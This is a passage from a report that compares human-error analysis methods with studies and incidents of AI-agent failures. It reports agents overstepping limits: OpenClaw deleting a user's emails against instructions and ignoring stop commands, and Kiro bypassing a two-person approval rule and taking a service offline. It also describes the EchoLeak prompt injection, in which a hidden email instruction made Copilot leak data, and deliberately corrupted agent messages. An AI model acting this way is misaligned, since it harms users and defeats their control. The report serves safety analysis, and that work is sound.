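Making the task analysis or map is one of the hardest parts of the job, so analysts who score well when given one may do badly when they have to make their own. The students in the SHERPA tests received the steps of the landing, and the analysts of the Uber crash received both the causes and diagrams of the system. In the refund example, finding cases A and B depended largely on whom the analyst had included.

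### Who ran the tests

Many of the testers had a stake in the results. Stanton helped create EAST-BL, Salmon helped create Net-HARMS, and both helped create the Human Error Template. They also co-wrote the 2022 comparison. That study does not appear to favor their own methods, though, since its scores are unimpressive and the method that identified the most risks, STPA, came from Leveson's group. The bigger concern is that a few overlapping teams have run nearly all these tests, so a weakness in their scoring would affect most of the evidence.

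The developers openly acknowledge that there is little evidence. Salmon, Read and colleagues write in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that for many system methods it is unclear whether the results are valid and reliable. They add that researchers have done little to answer a 1999 challenge to prove that the methods work. *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods* reviews books on the subject published in the 15 years or so after that challenge and reports very little change in the evidence they offer.

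### No direct contest, and no AI agent

No published test seems to have compared an error taxonomy directly with EAST-BL. Researchers have tested SHERPA against other ways of predicting a person's errors, and EAST-BL against other system methods, but these tests used different tasks and standards. The flight-deck graduates averaged 0.41 with SHERPA, which is in the same "weak to moderate" range as the results for EAST-BL, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because the analysts were looking for different things. The graduates had to predict errors at the controls that pilots would later report. A broken-links analyst looks for failures between people and organisations, which no pilot survey would record. The testers also counted the possible risks differently, so the two scores could differ even with identical analysts.

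There also seems to be no test in which analysts predict the failures of an AI agent. The closest is the one on the Uber crash, which involved an automated car. But the analysts were working after the crash, sorting causes that the researchers had given them, and did not have to predict what the car would do.

The SHERPA scores may overstate how well analysts would do in such a test. Stanton and Baber argue that analysts need to know both the method and the work. Stanton and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the work may matter less than people assume, because students who had never flown an aircraft did fairly well. But those students had pressed wrong buttons and misread displays in everyday life, and could draw on that experience when they judged which errors were credible. It would not have helped them foresee that an agent with the correct limit available would pay for the coat anyway.

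## What recorded failures and experiments with AI agents show

Analysts can study records of AI agents' failures to learn what errors to expect, since they cannot predict these from everyday experience. Since 2025 several research teams have sorted such records into categories. Their counts show roughly how many failures resemble human errors and how many involve information that did not reach its recipient. Other researchers have put faulty messages into teams of AI agents to measure the damage.

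### Where the records come from

The best-known collection covers teams of AI agents that divide up a task and message each other. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular software frameworks for building such teams. They read 150 traces closely to develop a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), then used a language model to apply it to 1,642 traces.

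In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied single agents working with tools. They gave three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3) tasks such as changing flight bookings, returning goods, moving files and retrieving medical records. The agents failed 142 tasks over 3,656 exchanges with their tools. Song and colleagues divided each task into subtasks and labelled only the first one that went wrong, because an early error can spoil every later step.

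In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 software projects and sorted a sample of 385 faults into 34 types. These types describe what developers had to repair, which may be quite different from what an agent did wrong in a particular job.

The newest models appear in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work for different people or companies, such as a buyer's agent dealing with a seller's. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private files and could reach the others only by message. The researchers found 20 failure modes but caution that their results don't show how often each occurs.

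Apart from the bug reports, nearly all of this material comes from benchmarks and staged scenarios, where researchers set the task and know the right answer. The mix of failures depends heavily on the task. When GPT-4.1 worked with medical records, 10 of its 11 failures involved not finding all the information. When it worked with customer service records, it reached its limit on text or turns in five of its six failures. The refund shop could use these studies as lists of failures to look for, but it could not assume its own agent would fail in the same proportions.

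### How far to trust the labels

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between people who label the same material. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Three annotators using MAST reached a high kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces. The published share for each failure mode comes from the language model's labels.

Language models can be poor at diagnosing failures. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted failures into successful runs so that they knew the right diagnosis. The best unaided model they tried, GPT-5.1, was correct about 18% of the time. Their own tool, AgentScope, turns the trace into a graph of reasoning and actions, then checks it against a separate rule for each type of failure. Its accuracy ranged from 28% to 54%. The MAST labels may well be more accurate than this, because noting every failure that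 occurs somewhere in a trace is easier than picking out the one that decided the outcome, as AgentScope has to do. But *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models given the same answers and the same definitions disagreed about why a team had failed. Many failed runs ended without any error signal that could have settled the disagreement.

A failure mode can also be present without having caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. "Incorrect verification", in which an agent approves wrong output, appeared in 66% of the failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 14% of the successful ones. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of the failed runs and half of the successful ones. These differences suggest that incorrect verification contributes to failure, but counting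 it only in failed runs would exaggerate its effect.

The share of failures in each category also changed between versions of the MAST study. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on the limits of AI agents, repeats earlier figures of 42% for specification and system design, 37% for problems between agents and 21% for checking and stopping. The later figures are 44%, 32% and 24%, so differences of a few points between categories mean little.

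### Slips, lapses and mistakes in the traces

The table compares the 14 MAST failure modes with human error categories and the broken-links method. The shares come from Cemri and colleagues, who did not make either comparison. The last two columns are this report's judgement, based on their definitions, and another analyst could place several rows differently.

| What the agent does | Share of failures | Nearest human category | Would a broken-links analysis find it? |
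|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% | Slip, mistake or violation, depending on the cause | No |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Slip, mistake or violation, depending on the cause | No |
| Repeats a finished step | 15.7% | Lapse, if it has lost track | No |
| Loses the history of the conversation | 2.8% | Lapse | Yes |
| Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Mistake | If nobody told it when to stop |
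| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Lapse | Yes |
| Does not ask about something unclear | 6.8% | Mistake | Yes |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Slip | No |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | Lapse, mistake or violation | Yes |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Slip or mistake | No |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Slip | No |
| Stops too soon | 6.2% | Lapse or mistake | If it stops before information has arrived |
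| Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% | Lapse or mistake | If a result never reaches the next step |
| Checks wrongly | 9.1% | Mistake | No |

In outward form, the failures of AI teams are mostly familiar. A human clerk could do everything in the first column, and a list of error modes written for people would cover much of the table. SHERPA doesn't include the most common failure, repeating a finished step, but the shop could take that entry from another list of human errors, such as the Human Error Template.

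Reason's types are much harder to apply. Six of the 14 rows could fit more than one type, because the definition doesn't indicate why the agent failed. The clearest match is an agent that acts against its own reasoning. If the refund agent writes that the coat is too old and then pays the refund, that is a slip, provided the written reasoning was its real plan.

Song and colleagues provide better evidence of a mechanism like the one behind human slips. Their agents made elementary errors with data they had already collected. They compared prices wrongly, miscalculated averages or picked the wrong item as the most expensive. The model consistently got the same operations right when Song and colleagues gave it only the figures it needed. It also applied the airline's rules on changing bookings correctly when it was given them in isolation. Song and colleagues conclude that the model could do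 the work but was distracted by irrelevant material in its input, such as old tool outputs.

This partly answers the objection to using human mechanisms for software. Distraction makes people skip steps, and something with a similar effect seems to make AI agents miscalculate. An analyst can therefore predict that the refund agent will make more errors on a claim with 40 earlier emails attached. To reduce such errors, Song and colleagues had the tools do the arithmetic, for example by returning products already sorted by price. They also had the booking tool reject changes the airline's rules forbid, which resembles the limit check proposed in the SHERPA analysis of case B.

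Longer tasks seem to make the problem worse. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of agents that use websites, which succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of other interactions. The information was still in the agents' input, but they lost track of their objective and got stuck in loops. Newer models can manage much longer tasks, so the figures are out of date, but the test is still worth running on any agent that handles long cases.

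### Failures with no good human counterpart

Some failures occur when software exchanges data, because many agent teams need each answer in an exact format that the next program can read. *MASLab* (2025) examined one framework running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the failures were answers in the wrong format, and the rest were wrong answers. A human supervisor would probably still read a correct answer in the wrong format, but a program may reject it, causing the whole task to fail.

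The bug reports contain many faults of this kind. Shah and colleagues attribute 28% of faults to mismatches in data, where one component produces something that the next cannot interpret, and another 22% to changes in outside software that the agent's software relies on. In one project, installation failed because the agent software needed a library that did not support Windows. An analyst using SHERPA on the agent's task would be unlikely to predict this failure, since no operation in the task has gone wrong.

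Shah and colleagues asked 145 developers whether the taxonomy matched their experience. They rated its fault types 3.97 out of 5 for relevance on average, and 84% said it covered the faults they had met. But fewer than half had worked with agents for a year or more, and some wanted more detail on coordination between agents. The survey also did not test whether two people would put the same fault in the same category.

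AI agents can also call tools that do not exist. Albayaydh and colleagues report a taxonomy of tool errors that includes invented function names, along with more ordinary errors such as wrong values and repeated calls. Agents may also fail to recognise tools that do exist. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one of the other agents could reach the web. That agent's built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, so the agent reported that it had no access. It never tried the command line, which would have worked. In another run, an agent with the same access used the command line to find that Spain had won.

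People also misjudge their own abilities, but an analyst would normally expect a clerk to know whether the office has a telephone. With an AI agent, the analyst has to ask both what abilities it has and whether it will act as though it has them.

### How many failures a link analysis could find

The four "yes" rows in the MAST table add up to about 13% of failures, or 39% with the three rows that depend on the circumstances. The clearest example of a broken link, an agent not sharing information it has, accounts for less than 1%.

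The 32% of failures that Cemri and colleagues classify as "inter-agent misalignment" would be a misleading measure of how often messages between agents go missing. In almost two-thirds of these failures, an agent drifts away from the task or acts against its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone.

For single agents, the relevant links are between the agent and its tools. The next table gives Song and colleagues' counts for GPT-4.1 on 150 tasks, before and after they changed the tools but not the model or its instructions.

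| Failure | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Agent does not collect all the information it needs | 13 | 2 |
| State awareness | Agent is wrong about where it is, such as which folder it is in | 3 | 1 |
| Processing tool output | Agent has the data but compares, sorts or calculates wrongly | 14 | 6 |
| Domain rules | Agent breaks a rule, or refuses something the rules allow | 4 | 4 |
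| User instructions | Agent does not do what the user asked | 7 | 11 |
| Resources | Agent runs out of turns or text | 12 | 8 |
| Total | | 53 | 32 |

A link analysis could find the navigation failures, which make up 25% of all failures before the changes. It could perhaps also find the failures of state awareness, which would raise the share to 30%. In both kinds of failure, the agent lacks a fact that it could have got from its surroundings.

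In the medical tasks, the tool for retrieving records returned only some of them by default, and the agent often treated these as the complete set. When Song and colleagues had the tool report how many records existed and how many it had returned, the ten navigation failures on these tasks disappeared. This is good evidence for the broken-links approach, because repairing the flow of information fixed the problem without any improvement to the agent. But reading more records also meant using more text, which caused four medical tasks to fail instead. Across all the tasks, failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 7 to 11, which Song and colleagues attribute to failures that earlier ones had been hiding.

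Song and colleagues used these same tasks to design their changes. Across all three models, the success rate rose by an average of 11.8% on those tasks and 7.0% on tasks they had set aside.

Data mismatches, which make up 28% of faults in the bug reports, are the clearest link failures because the receiver gets something it cannot use. The share rises to 44% if we add unstable connections to the AI model, changes in outside services, and wrong passwords or keys.

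The three ranges (13–39%, 25–30% and 28–44%) measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. But in each set, more than half of the failures are outside the scope of a broken-links analysis, so the shop could not rely on that analysis alone.

Benchmarks probably understate how often links would fail at work. Their rules rarely change halfway through, and they have no managers who could fail to announce a new policy, so case A has little chance to occur. There is also little research on links between agents. Only 2 of the 27 papers in Albayaydh and colleagues' synthesis focus mainly on coordination.

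Bi and colleagues' taxonomy would make such estimates easier. It has separate categories for agents that lack essential information, agents that overlook information they have, and agents that use invalid information. Case A would go under "wrong context" and case B under "instruction unfollowing". Researchers who labelled real failures this way could directly count how many began with information that did not arrive. The failures that Bi and colleagues inserted cannot provide that count because the team chose their frequency.

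### Links that agents do not use

AI agents often fail to use working links, whereas a broken-links analyst assumes that information passes along every link on the map until something breaks it. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, a lead agent wrote a document while two to four specialists held some of the papers. The lead could see a directory of the specialists, but whether it contacted them depended mostly on the wording of the assignment. If the assignment named the papers that each specialist held, the lead usually asked for them. Otherwise, it often contacted none of them.

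One lead agent, drafting advice on a fee letter, reported that the commitment letter was not available for review. A colleague had the letter, and one message would have been enough to get it. The broken-links method would deal with this failure well, because the analyst would have to ask what happens if the commitment letter does not reach the lead. The runs support the obvious remedy of naming the document and its holder in the assignment.

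The same study shows how easily false information spreads. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents did sometimes repeat calculations, and they relied on checks the system required. When an agent in the World Cup scenario wrongly said that it had no web access, the rest of the team did not challenge the claim and had no way to answer the question. An analyst who considered only missing messages would not predict this failure, because the message arrived but was false.

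Even noticing a false message may not help. In a shopping scenario, a buyer's agent was trying to buy eight tents. The seller's agent said that only two were left, although the warehouse had 40. The buyer's agent saw that a public shipping record contradicted this claim and asked about it. The seller's agent repeated the claim, and the buyer's agent gave up the purchase. As in case B, the agent decided wrongly despite having the information it needed.

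A true message can also do harm. Two agents settling a dispute over a service failure agreed on a credit of $24,000, and the result passed all ten outcome checks. However, the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct. The best protection would have been to break that link for that information.

### Corrupting the messages on purpose

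In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced faults deliberately, rather than studying traces of failures that happened to occur, to measure how much one faulty agent harms a team's work. They used six existing systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent faulty at a time without telling the others.

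The researchers introduced errors in two ways. The first was to rewrite an agent's instructions so that it would do its job but add errors that were hard to spot. The second was to leave the agent unchanged and alter its messages on their way to the other agents, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines of every message. The second method tests a link more directly because the sender works normally and only the information is wrong.

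The damage depended on how the team was organised.

| Team structure | How messages travel | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent sits above others who talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other, with nobody in charge | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the answer and can discard a bad one. In a chain, each agent sees only what the previous one passes on. The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault, but each structure was tested with only two systems, and one of the linear systems and one of the flat ones did only the programming task. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives falls of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies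 instead of 5.5%.

The type of task mattered about as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6% in programming, 9.9% in arithmetic puzzles, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. A small error can stop a program from working, while a slightly worse word in a translation does less harm. The refund task is more like programming, because a single wrong number changes whether the shop pays.

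Obvious errors did less damage than plausible ones. The other agents caught code with syntax errors more easily than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three of the systems, raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. Adding a comment that the bug had been corrected was enough to get wrong code past all six systems. Case A is dangerous for the same reason. A 60-day refund limit looks normal, whereas a blank or a limit of 6,000 days might make the agent stop.

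Faults in agents that give instructions did somewhat more harm than faults in those that carry them out. In one system, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In another, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. These gaps are small but consistent with the broken-links method's emphasis on people far from the action, such as the duty holder.

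Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. They told every agent that it could challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all the messages. The table gives the programming scores of a linear team of three agents.

| | No defence | Both defences |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| One faulty agent | 43.3 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 73.8 |

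The defences recovered 96% of the loss from the faulty agent and 93% of the loss from the altered messages. For the refund shop, this supports putting a check on the link that carries the limit. The result may overstate how well the inspector works, because the errors were planted and an inspector running on the same model would not tend to share them.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are also several generations old. Today's models are much better at finding faults in code, so the same experiment would probably give smaller losses. But that ability helps little if agents don't look for errors, and the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, which used 2026 models, did not check each other's facts unless something made them.

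### Whether a broken link always does harm

Huang and colleagues altered messages but did not remove any, so they did not test the effect of missing information. Other evidence suggests missing information can be just as serious as wrong information. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which users left out details that a tool required, and the models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking for them. This supports the assumption in the refund table that an agent given no limit will guess one, at least for models of that time.

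Some links are essential. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' World Cup scenario, the team failed when no agent had web access, except in one run where an agent found a way around the restriction. The team usually succeeded when one agent had access, and giving access to every agent added little. The analyst's table would have a row for each agent's web connection, but losing one of several connections matters far less than losing the only one. An analyst who breaks one link at a time can discover this by asking whether the information could arrive by another route.

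Elsewhere, teams lost contact without much effect on their scores. Shekkizhar and colleagues print several examples of legal work in which the lead agent wrote to nobody, and the documents still scored between 0.74 and 0.91 out of 1. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate the average. The scores may also hide real harm, because graders gave credit for what a document covered, and a long document could cover a lot even with papers missing. In the run that scored 0.91, the agent reported on whether a property met zoning rules without obtaining the rules from its only colleague, who held them. It relied on another report's account of them instead, which a client might regard as a serious failure.

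More communication did not reliably help. In contract negotiations, teams of four agents scored lower than teams of two. In the legal work, documents scored higher when the lead had contacted every specialist, but the difference shrank when Shekkizhar and colleagues compared runs with the same kind of lead. Better leads may simply contact more specialists. Nobody removed a link while holding the rest constant, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a link.

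Huang and colleagues found that corrupting a message can even improve the result, by up to 12.1% in a system where two agents debate and a third judges. They suggest that an obvious planted error can prompt another agent to ask for a correction, which sometimes also removes an older error that nobody had noticed. They also suggest that an odd message can break up a debate in which copies of one model keep repeating the same view. The improvement shows that the messages the researchers replaced were contributing little, but it isn't a reason to add errors.

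Links between agents can do harm even when they work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents estimated a probability and then criticised one another's estimates. The pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority estimate, which might have survived if the agents had not seen the criticism. This is a single case, but Song and colleagues' finding about distraction also suggests that working links can do harm, because every extra message adds to the text an agent has to search for what matters.

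A table that counts every broken link as a risk will therefore include some breaks that do no harm and a few that would help. Many of the 363 risks on the MILTON map or the 137 in the Hawk study could be harmless, and the tables don't show which. A team could find out by running trials with each link cut, but only if it measured the right things. If the refund shop checked only whether customers received an answer, it could cut the link that carries the refund limit and see no difference.

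## How each approach explains real accidents and incidents

Researchers running an experiment know which message they corrupted, but accident investigators have to work out what went wrong from the surviving evidence. They can often describe the same event either as someone's error or as a broken link. The choice matters if one description leads them to a remedy they would miss using the other.

### Three accidents before AI agents

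Stanton and Harvey reinterpret three transport accidents as failures to pass on information. The Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737. The pilots shut down the right engine, and the aircraft crashed near the English village of Kegworth, killing 47. In 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit a high-speed train, killing 31. The table lists Stanton and Harvey's descriptions beside the closest SHERPA error modes.

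| Accident | Error mode | Broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Herald of Free Enterprise | Action omitted (closing the bow doors); check omitted | State of the doors did not reach the bridge |
| Kegworth | Right operation on wrong object | Pilots did not learn from the aircraft which engine was on fire |
| Ladbroke Grove | Information not obtained, or wrong information obtained | Driver did not learn from the signal that he had to stop |

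The official inquiry into the Herald found that the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer in charge of loading had not made sure they were closed, and the captain assumed all was well because nobody had reported a problem. The broken-link description shifts attention from the crewman to the bridge, where a light showing the state of the doors would have warned the captain. SHERPA could lead to the same light, because the analyst has to ask at which later step someone could notice the open doors. Captains at the company had already asked for such lights, but managers had turned them down. No link was broken there, because the managers received the request and made a bad decision with the information they had.

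Stanton and Harvey cite a 2010 study by Griffin, Young and Stanton, which named the broken link between the engine vibration indicator and the pilots as one cause of the Kegworth crash. The indicator showed strong vibration in the left engine. According to the official investigation, neither pilot remembered seeing this, and the captain had learned on other aircraft not to rely on such gauges. "Broken link" covers both a display that is hard to read and a pilot who distrusts it, but a clearer display would fix only the first problem. To choose a remedy, the investigator still has to ask what the pilots were thinking.

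The network adds more when the analyst looks beyond the cockpit. Some of the cabin crew and passengers saw flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. A map of who could pass information to whom would include the cabin, which an analysis of the pilots' steps would probably leave out. The remedy is to train cabin crew and pilots to share what they see in an emergency.

The driver at Ladbroke Grove sped up as he passed a red signal and died in the crash, so nobody could ask him what he had seen. An investigator can record that the warning did not get through without deciding whether he misread the signal, overlooked it or could not see it in the low sun. Again, an earlier broken link suggests another remedy. Trains had passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years, but the driver, who had qualified two weeks earlier, had not learned this in training.

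Stanton and Harvey describe each accident in one sentence that names only the last link before it, and the new wording adds little there. The links to the cabin crew and the driver's trainers are more useful, but official investigators found both without drawing a network. The three accidents therefore illustrate the broken-links idea but do not show that an analyst using it would have found anything new.

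### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

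The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The table shows how each approach explains the main findings.

| Finding | HFACS | Broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Operator looked at her phone | Violation, probably routine | Sight of the road did not reach her |
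| Uber's managers rarely reviewed video of operators at work | Unsafe supervision | Operator's habits did not reach managers |
| Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one | Organisational influence | Nobody was left to warn the operator |
| Software discarded an object's past movement whenever it reclassified it | No clear category | Tracking history did not reach the step that predicts paths |
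| Software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact | No clear category | Detection did not reach the operator in time |
| Designers did not allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Organisational influence, at most | None |

HFACS covers the people well but the software badly. The broken-links approach covers both and points to an obvious remedy, warning the operator as soon as the software cannot reliably identify what is ahead. However, an analyst would find the lost tracking history only by mapping the software's internal components, because a map with one node for "the car" would not show it. The last row resembles case B because the software had the sensor data but its design caused it to process the data wrongly.

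Analysts have used the crash to try out other methods, including the three in the 2023 reliability test. AcciMap's levels can include Arizona's weak oversight of test cars, which the NTSB also criticised. STAMP-CAST examines what each controller knew and could do, so it would highlight that the operator had to supervise software that gave her almost no information, and that Uber chose to switch off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In AcciNet, some of the causes would belong to the tasks of hiring and monitoring operators, and like the other methods, it can attribute causes to both the operator and the company.

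### EchoLeak: a message that should not have been an order

EchoLeak was a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it in 2025.

Ezell and colleagues explain the Copilot incident with their three kinds of cause. The system factor is that the software around the model neither filtered out the hostile email nor stopped confidential data from going to an outsider. The contextual factor is that Copilot had access to an inbox where an attacker could place text. The cognitive error was in either understanding or decision-making, two of their four cognitive functions, but public information does not show which.

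A standard broken-links analysis would miss EchoLeak, because the email arrived and Copilot read it, as it was supposed to. The fault was that the link also let a stranger give Copilot instructions, when it should only have let them supply text for it to read.

An analyst could catch this by marking each link on the map as carrying information, instructions or both, and then asking what would happen if instructions arrived on a link meant only for information. They would also have to ask about connections that should not exist, such as the one from Copilot to the attacker. In STPA's terms, the attacker became a controller who was missing from the map. Both approaches lead to remedies that Ezell and colleagues' system factors already suggest, which are filtering what comes in and restricting what can go out. Restricting what can go out is useful even if nobody learns why the model complied.

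### OpenClaw: a lost instruction?

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it what it was doing, and in each of the next three minutes she told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She had to run to her computer to end it. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduced her posts and described her screenshots.

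An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the agent's software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "it lost my original instruction". The same request had worked on a small test inbox.

Yue gives a first-hand account of what she asked and what she saw, but the posts that Willison reproduces do not include the summary. She was also unsure of the full explanation. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to "be proactive", and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had not worked out whether she had missed one.

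The agent's account conflicts with hers. Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, reports that when Yue later asked if it remembered her instruction not to act, it replied: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence of a violation, because Yue's question itself mentioned the rule. The agent may also have looked the rule up. According to OpenClaw's documentation from two months later, the full conversation stays on disk and compaction changes only what the model sees next.

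The instruction probably dropped out of the model's working text, but the public evidence does not prove it. Losing the instruction would not explain why Yue's later messages failed to stop the agent. Either those messages did not reach the model while it was running commands, which would be a broken link, or they reached the model and it continued.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Lost in Context Compaction* that Yue's explanation is plausible. They gave an agent running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B much the same job and kind of instruction as in the incident, and used the same compaction prompt. After compaction, they sent the agent a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion.

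| Situation | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, instruction kept in the summary | 25 | 2 |
| After compaction, instruction missing from the summary | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, user repeats the instruction | 100 | 13 |

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary omitted the instruction and in 8% of those where the summary included it. The sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of the follow-up message. Repeating the instruction more than halved the deletions but did not prevent all of them, so missing information was probably not the only cause.

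Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven other models on workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries but in 53% when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

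The results indicate that both the summarising model and the acting model contribute to the failure, although Chen attributes it only to the summarising model. Working from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule in 33% of runs and DeepSeek itself in 93%, so what the acting model does once the rule has gone also matters. Each pair of models had only 15 runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

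### A lapse, a broken link or both

Whether the OpenClaw case was a lapse or a broken link depends on how the analyst draws the agent on the map. If the agent is a single node, Yue's instruction reached it, so that link worked. The agent then lost the instruction, which looks like a lapse. If the summarising and acting steps are separate nodes, the instruction failed to pass from one to the other, and the case is a broken link much like case A.

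The two descriptions are compatible, but the broken link describes the mechanism more accurately. Human lapses come from distraction and interruption, but here a model wrote a summary to keep the task going and left out a restriction on how to do it. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own arbitrary rules, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The refund shop's 30-day limit is an arbitrary company rule, so the agent could lose it partway through a long claim even if the database were up to date.

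Treating the case as a lapse suggests a reminder as the remedy, which helped only partly, while treating it as a broken link suggests keeping the instruction outside the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that stores such instructions separately and adds them back after compaction. It preserved more than 90% of instructions, compared with an average of 17% under ordinary compaction.

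Taking away the agent's ability to delete is more reliable than either of these remedies. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which required only permission to read. An analyst could reach this remedy from an STPA table, by asking when a delete command would be unsafe, or from a SHERPA table with a column for remedies. Human error categories are still useful for describing Yue's own part in the incident. Like the Tempe operator, she was supervising a machine that usually worked. She called her part a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

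### Classifying incidents by what the person could do

In their taxonomy, Wang, Zhu and colleagues class the OpenClaw case as a failed intervention, because Yue recognised the problem but could not stop it. That holds whether the agent had lost her instruction, ignored it or followed a different one, so the taxonomy avoids the choice between error and broken link. The classification also suggests another remedy, a stop control that works from a phone.

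The researchers began with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on media reports. They searched for agent products and related terms and removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They checked each candidate against its sources and discarded 255, for example because no agent was involved or nothing had gone wrong, leaving 695 incidents.

To develop the categories, two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 of the incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They relied on what the reports showed and did not infer what an agent intended. An incident could belong to several categories. In the table, "high autonomy" means the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

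| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
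| | Failed intervention or handover to a person | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Authority extends beyond its purpose | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |

A broken-links analyst could explain failures in several of these categories. In the first three and in undetected failures, a person does not receive information they need. In a failed intervention, a command may not reach the agent. The other categories mostly concern power, time or habit. In December 2025, for instance, an engineer at Amazon assigned the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a service in China offline for about 13 hours. As in EchoLeak, the connection worked but carried authority that it should not have.

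Two of the researchers separately classified 139 incidents and agreed well, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 depending on the category. They had written the categories together, so outsiders might agree less. The counts cover what journalists reported and don't measure how often each failure happens. The researchers warn that most high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the differences between the two columns may partly reflect newer products.

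### Hindsight and second-hand records

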